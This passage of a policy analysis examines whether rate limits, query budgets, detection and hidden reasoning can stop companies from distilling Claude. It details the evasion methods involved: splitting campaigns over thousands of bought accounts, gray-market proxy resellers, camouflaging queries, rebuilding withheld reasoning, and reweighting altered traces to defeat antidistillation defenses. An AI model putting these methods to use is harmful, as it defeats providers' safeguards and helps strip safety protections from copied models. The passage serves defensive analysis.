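Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. He multiplied their 16.4 million exchanges by 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. For comparison, the supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which Lambert worked on, has about 20 billion tokens, and he thinks making it ten times as large would be very reasonable. By that standard, the two companies had collected enough text to meaningfully improve their models' post-training.

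The range may be far too high if most exchanges were steps in agent work, which consist mainly of repeated input. SWE-smith's exchanges each added roughly 900 new tokens, 220 of them written by the teacher model. At that rate, all 16.4 million exchanges would contain about 15 billion tokens of distinct text, including 3.6 billion from Claude. The true amount is probably higher, since newer models reason at greater length between steps.

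The uncertainty is even larger for Alibaba. Its 151 million exchanges could contain 137 billion tokens of distinct text if each contained about 900, as in SWE-smith, or 3.8 trillion at the top of Lambert's range. The higher figure would be large even for pretraining, since it is about a fifth of the number of tokens Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2.5.

Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next major model. Lambert considered them barely enough for a substantive experiment, probably run by a small team that most of the company didn't know about. Lambert also thought it extremely unlikely that the grading requests were part of a live RL run, because DeepSeek had spread its access over so many accounts.

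The published RL runs support the point about scale. Hong and colleagues used about 136,000 grading calls to train one small student model in mathematics alone, so 150,000 exchanges divided among three purposes would do little to train a much larger model. They could still help with a narrow purpose, such as building a set of rubrics or tasks. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July, five months after Lambert wrote, are well beyond the size of a small experiment.

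### How much did the campaigns help?

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim about distillation's effect, calling it the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". They infer this partly from the campaigns' size and sophistication. Lambert agreed in February that Anthropic had good reason to be concerned, but didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training.

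Lambert argues that the effect is hard to measure. The number of tokens is a crude guide, because outputs from a good teacher can unexpectedly make a student worse, depending on what else is in its training data. A company therefore has to do its own research to learn which outputs help, and two companies with the same transcripts could get very different results.

Nobody outside the companies knows what else they used. Anthropic can count only the exchanges with Claude that it detects, and the companies may also collect outputs from other US models. If a new model improves, the gain could come from Claude's outputs, better RL or a better pretrained model.

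The volumes have grown roughly tenfold since Lambert wrote, which makes a small effect less likely. But much of that growth may be customers' requests and data cleaning, and returns diminish as datasets get larger. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs, and only the accused companies have the data for that.

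## Which uses can rate limits and query budgets constrain?

Of the uses compared here, a cap on volume could seriously slow only the collection of hundreds of thousands of reasoning traces, and only if the provider knows which accounts belong to the same customer. Live grading is the easiest use to interrupt, but most developers could replace the frontier model with a judge model on their own hardware. Preference labels, training tasks and sets of a thousand traces require so few outputs that any cap low enough to constrain them would be too low for ordinary customers to work under.

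### Judging each use

Rate limits and query budgets constrain a use more if it needs many outputs, can't tolerate interruptions, produces unusual traffic, and has no substitute for the frontier model.

| Use | Volume | Needs uninterrupted service | Stands out from ordinary use | Other sources | Can limits constrain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 curated traces | Very small | No | No | Many | No |
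| 100,000 to 800,000 traces | Largest output | No | Only across accounts | Many, but from weaker teachers | Yes, per organisation |
| Agent trajectories | Many calls, little output | Only during a task | Hardly | Good, except for the hardest tasks | Partly |
| Preference labels and tasks | Small | No | Slightly | Good | No |
| Live grading | Many short calls | Yes | Yes | Good, with a clear rubric | Yes, but developers can switch judges |

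A thousand traces from Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $400, which fits within the monthly spending cap on Anthropic's lowest standard tier. One large customer could collect 59,029 traces, the number that s1's developers filtered, in half a day. Better detection wouldn't help much either. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) simulated extraction campaigns and trained small student models on the data each one collected. A student that already had some skill at school mathematics gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts and nothing more from 900. Hiding the campaign behind prompts that resembled ordinary use didn't reduce the gain.

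At Fable 5.2's list price, 800,000 traces would cost more than the monthly cap on Anthropic's highest standard tier. But a developer can spread the queries over several months, and a partial set is still useful. In the OpenThoughts experiments, a small student model trained on 100,000 traces scored 12 points lower on the AIME than one trained on 1.2 million. A limit that cut a developer's data by a factor of ten might therefore weaken the student only moderately.

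Agent trajectories use little output, and nearly all their input is repeated text, which Anthropic doesn't count toward its rate limits. If Anthropic counted it, the limits would restrict trajectory collection much more, but they would equally restrict every programmer who uses a coding agent. A developer whose account is closed in the middle of a task loses only that attempt. OpenThoughts-Agent compared five teachers and showed that for many tasks an open-weight teacher is at least as good as a frontier model. Limits therefore matter mainly for tasks that only a frontier model can solve.

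Together, labels for 60,000 preference pairs and 20,000 tasks with tests would cost less than $6,000. A developer can collect the labels and tasks slowly and reuse them, and open-weight models can do much of the same work. Olmo 3's developers built 200,000 preference pairs without a judge.

Live grading is more exposed to rate limits because the requests arrive in bursts. A run with 256 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt sends 4,096 similar requests after each step. If the provider allowed 50 requests per minute, grading each step would take 82 minutes, and grading a run of 500 steps would take 28 days. But student models trained with an open-weight judge and a good rubric did about as well as those trained with Claude as the judge, so a developer who faced such delays would probably switch to an open-weight judge. A limit would constrain developers more where no local judge is good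 enough, perhaps in grading long proofs or large software projects.

### Why a limit on each account fails

These estimates assume that the developer uses one account. With 1,000 accounts, each would need to collect 800 of the 800,000 traces. Those 800 traces would cost $323, which is below the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's lowest standard tier. With 25,000 accounts, about as many as in Alibaba's spring campaign, each would need to collect 32 traces, and the 2,048,000 live grades would come to 82 per account.

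No cap on individual accounts can prevent this without also stopping ordinary work. A programmer whose coding agent attempts ten tasks a day, at 35 exchanges each, makes 350 exchanges a day, 13 times the daily average per account in Alibaba's spring campaign.

Many older detection methods can miss extraction that is spread across several accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that two well-known ones, PRADA and SEAT, assume that an attacker does all of the extraction from one account. When Khilar split simulated campaigns across 50 accounts, monitors that judged each account separately caught them in at most 1% of weeks.

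Accounts are also easy to buy. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a gray market that sells access to US models in mainland China, where the developers don't offer it. Some intermediaries register accounts in bulk, and others supply foreign phone numbers or handle local payments. Proxy services called transfer stations pass on requests and hide where they came from. Customers pay as much as 70 to 90% below the official price, partly because the sellers use free sign-up credits and split one subscription among several people.

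Blocking one route may not interrupt the work for long. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and platforms and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

### What a limit on each organisation requires

A budget for each verified organisation would remove the advantage of having many accounts. Suppose a provider allowed each organisation 100 million output tokens a month, worth $4,000 at Fable 5.2's list price. Using the estimates from the cost comparison above, one organisation would need the following time for each use:

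| Use | Output tokens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 traces | 10 million | 0.1 |
| 60,000 preference labels | 12 million | 0.1 |
| 20,000 tasks with tests | 86 million | 0.9 |
| 2,048,000 live grades | 102 million | 1.0 |
| 5,000 agent trajectories | 138 million | 1.4 |
| 100,000 traces | 1 billion | 10 |
| 800,000 traces | 8 billion | 80 |

With this budget, collecting the largest set would take more than six years, but it would hardly delay most of the other uses. The budget would also restrict honest customers. The SERA project estimated that an agent wrote about 7,700 tokens per attempt at fixing a bug, so a company of 100 programmers would use up the budget if each had an agent make about six attempts per working day. The provider could raise the budget for such a company, but would then need a way to check how the company uses the outputs.

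The budget also depends on identity checks that intermediaries can't defeat. Uren reports that intermediaries already produce fake identity documents, and that agents travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for checks in person. A company's owners and business would be harder to fake, but a shell company might still pass verification.

A single budget would also have to cover every way of reaching the model. Customers can use Claude directly, through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud, through services that combine many models, or through a subscription. Apps that pass on their users' requests are also hard to limit, because a large app can have good reasons for using billions of tokens. Unless the provider made each app identify its heavy users, a distiller could collect outputs as one of them.

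### Detecting accounts that work together

Where identity checks fail, a provider can look for groups of accounts that send similar requests. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts form a clear pattern.

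Khilar tested how much a provider could learn from requests alone, without being able to link accounts through payments or devices. Khilar added simulated campaigns to WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Each campaign used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week. Three detectors were then run on 17 weeks of data that had not been used to design them. The detectors caught campaigns built from a mathematics dataset in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When half of a campaign's requests were ordinary prompts, one detector still caught it in 50 to 96% of weeks, but the other two never did.

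The main difficulty is that ordinary users also act in groups. Students submit the same homework problems, and companies run the same script from several accounts. Khilar explains that a detector can flag a campaign only when it looks more unusual than every ordinary group active that week. In earlier tests, honest teams running a standard mathematics benchmark from 3 or 10 accounts triggered one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

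Khilar also gives a mathematical limit. Suppose a group of ordinary users that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks. Then any test with a false-alarm rate of at most α satisfies

detection rate ≤ α ÷ π

If such a group appears in 10% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the provider can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. Relayed customer requests are therefore the hardest case, since they may look exactly like ordinary requests. Moonshot's relay, as Anthropic describes it, is consistent with this, with about six requests per account per day.

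These results probably overstate how well a large provider could detect campaigns, because the campaigns made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was sensitive enough and raised few enough false alarms to be usable. Thresholds learned from past weeks can also fail if a growing campaign was already active in those weeks, which cut the best detector's success from 98% to 32%.

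The method may be more useful for finding the rest of a campaign's accounts once some are known. Starting from 30% of the accounts, it found 96 to 100% of all of them, although this test assumed the provider knew how large the campaign was. Payment or device records could identify the first accounts.

Avoiding detection also reduces how much a student gains when it has to learn something new. A student with almost no skill at school mathematics gained 10.4 points from 3,000 requests in a campaign that made no attempt to hide, but at most 4.4 points from campaigns that escaped every detector. The exact ratio between these gains means little, because the student was tiny and the smaller gain amounts to about 18 answers on a 400-question test. Together with the result for the more skilled student, however, the difference suggests that detection limits the learning of new abilities more than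 the improvement of abilities a student already largely has.

Rate limits could help with detection too. Khilar suggests slowing a suspected group of accounts at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with a backup system 82 to 98% of the time. The full test takes about three months.

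### Data that no new limit reaches

A new limit doesn't affect outputs that people already have. OpenThoughts3's 1.2 million traces, OpenThoughts-Agent's 100,000 trajectories and UltraFeedback's scores are public. These datasets become less useful as newer models surpass the teachers that produced them, but they still provide much of the data needed to train a weaker student.

Resold transcripts keep the supply of model outputs up to date. According to Uren, transfer stations sell logs of their users' requests and the model's responses to Chinese AI companies, which helps the stations charge low prices. Limits on the distiller's own accounts don't affect this supply, because the logged requests come from other people doing their own work. To reduce it, the provider would have to shut down these intermediaries or make the transcripts less useful for training.

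Open-weight teachers have no query limits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill one of them, DeepSeek-R1. A developer needs a proprietary model mainly for what open-weight models can't yet do.

This matters more for some abilities than for others. Interconnects argues that data from the leading model in an area can bring very large gains to a company that hasn't built its own training process for that area. But it describes most distillation as routine cleaning and refining of existing data, which many models can do, even if one is usually best. A strict limit on one model would make that work worse or more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

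### Anthropic's results in October 2026

The best evidence that a provider can reduce extraction comes from defenses that combine usage limits with limits on what the model reveals. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new defenses cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer.

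One part of the defense protects Claude's reasoning, which is returned encrypted. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on several recent models, only the account that created the reasoning or one linked to it can use it in a later request. A distiller whose account is banned therefore can't move the encrypted reasoning to a new account and try to extract it there. Anthropic also restricts changes to earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had used to expose the reasoning. This restriction first applied to accounts created from August 31, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, and now covers all API accounts on Fable 5.2.

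Anthropic also uses classifier models to recognize and block extraction attempts. It bans accounts that keep trying or puts stricter limits on their usage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. The reduction of up to 100 times covers all these measures, so it doesn't show how much the stricter limits contributed.

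The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but legitimate requests are far more common than attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifiers catch every attempt, about half of the blocked requests would be legitimate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, including those its distillation classifiers block. This makes repeated attempts more expensive, but honest customers also pay when their requests are blocked by mistake. If Anthropic charges for the input at Fable 5.2's list price, a blocked question of 500 tokens costs less than half a cent, while a blocked step in a coding task with 100,000 tokens of uncached context costs 80 cents. The charge could therefore burden an honest agent developer more than a distiller who sends short prompts.

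Anthropic estimated the reduction itself, and its figures can't include extraction it fails to detect. It says it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new defenses, and it doesn't know how long the results will last.

### Is one percent enough to train on?

Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone. One percent of that is still 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models. But reasoning tokens could fall by 99% without any fall in exchanges, if a distiller sent as many requests as before and received answers with almost none of the reasoning.

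The amount left depends on how much reasoning each exchange yielded before. The two rows below use 220 tokens, the average output per exchange in SWE-smith, and 10,000 tokens, the length assumed above for a full trace.

| Reasoning tokens per exchange | Total before | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 33 billion | 3.3 billion | 330 million |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | 151 billion | 15 billion |

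The smallest amount left, 330 million tokens, equals 33,000 full traces, and the largest equals 15 million traces. Both figures are based on the assumption that Alibaba obtained reasoning from every exchange, so the true amounts could be lower. A 99% cut might prevent a company from building a set of 800,000 traces, but it probably wouldn't prevent it from building a set of a thousand.

### Limiting the content instead of the count

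A provider that hides its model's reasoning hides it from every account, so a distiller can't get around this by using more accounts. The provider also doesn't need to know who its customers are. How well this works depends on how much a student model can still learn from the visible text.

Anthropic tested this by training student models on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by Xu (许) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the score by 8.6 points, but 71.8% is still high.

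*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also found that students learn something useful from the summaries that commercial frontier models provide. Its main experiments tested two defenses that alter the teacher's full traces as the teacher writes them. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the traces, either weighting them all equally or giving more weight to those that seemed most useful.

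| Traces | Student's GSM8K score, equal weights (%) | More weight on useful traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 57 | 57 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 34 | 52 |
| Product-of-Experts | 39 | 49 |

The first defense seemed to lower a student's accuracy by 23 points when the student treated all the traces equally. Most of that effect disappeared when the student concentrated on the useful traces, which it could do without making more requests. The alterations also lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87% to about 82%, and the altered traces took 1.6 to 2.9 times as long to generate.

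The number of requests matters more when the outputs are worse. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the number of calls a distiller can make from the number of different prompts it has. They tested antidistillation sampling with 5,231 school math problems. At the three mildest settings, making twice as many calls as there were problems almost restored the student model's accuracy.

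Adding a query budget to such a defense would restrict honest users as well as the distiller. The distiller needs more calls, but honest users also receive more wrong answers and have to ask again. When Libon and colleagues gave the distiller only as many calls as an honest user would need to get correct answers, the student still recovered nearly all its accuracy at the stronger settings. A budget tight enough to prevent that would also leave honest users without the answers they had paid for.

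If a model's reasoning is withheld, users see only its final responses. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write plausible reasoning that fits a question and its visible answer. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student model on DeepSeek's responses, paired with either the original reasoning or the reasoning their model wrote.

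| Training examples | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 15.0 |
| 5,000 with the original reasoning | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| 1,250 with rebuilt reasoning | 51.6 | 28.4 |
| 2,500 with rebuilt reasoning | 54.1 | 27.8 |
| 5,000 with rebuilt reasoning | 57.9 | 33.2 |

They also used responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which hides its reasoning. Adding rebuilt reasoning to the training data raised scores by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 6.4 points on MATH500, compared with training on the responses alone. A developer can add this reasoning without sending the teacher more requests.

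Hiding reasoning can still be useful. The student model was small and started with very low scores, so some of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer. The original reasoning may also have been a poor fit for such a small model. Anthropic's comparison on difficult programming tasks, which are closer to what the accused companies want, shows a clear advantage for full traces. For elementary mathematics, though, a little over a thousand visible responses can produce a large gain.

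### Are the controls worth their cost?

NSA, CISA and FBI make three main recommendations to US AI companies. The first is to detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for example by looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with unusually heavy use. The second is to subtly alter responses to suspected distillers. The third is for model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to share information so that they can recognize a campaign spread across several of them. None of the three is to lower usage limits for all customers.

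Altering responses only for suspects spares most customers the loss of quality. But a customer who is wrongly suspected may not notice subtly worse answers, as they would notice being blocked. The agencies say that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures, which honest customers are less likely to do.

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is mainly about national security. Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that prevent people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also argues that distillation undermines US export controls, because foreign companies can copy abilities they would otherwise need far more computing power to develop. In its view, much of the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends on US models, so that progress isn't evidence that export controls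 have failed.

Uren doubts that US restrictions short of a complete ban can work. The gray market also serves students, academics, programmers and hobbyists, so it would have customers even if no company wanted training data. Export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the US government lifted in June 2026, would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by keeping everyone from using the models. Uren thinks penalties against particular companies are more promising, but doubts that the US government will risk its relations with China to impose them.

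Epoch AI estimates that distillation could let a company come close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computing power, and with larger savings for narrow skills. That probably wouldn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If this is right, strict limits would slow the Chinese companies but wouldn't determine whether they catch up. But a several-fold saving is large, so the estimate isn't a strong argument against limits that barely affect honest users.

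Anthropic's October results are newer than both of these assessments and are evidence against the view that every measure short of a ban fails, although the gray market may not have had time to adapt. The measures behind these results also put some burden on ordinary developers. Software that shortens or rewrites earlier parts of a conversation may need changes, and developers who instead let Anthropic drop the earlier reasoning may pay for many more output tokens.

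Providers have a financial reason to restrict distillers less. According to Xu, Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of distillers' requests. At Fable 5.2's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $200,000 as cached input or $40 million as output. A competitor that accepts these requests can earn that money, and Anthropic warns that distillers will move to less protected models unless other providers adopt similar defenses.
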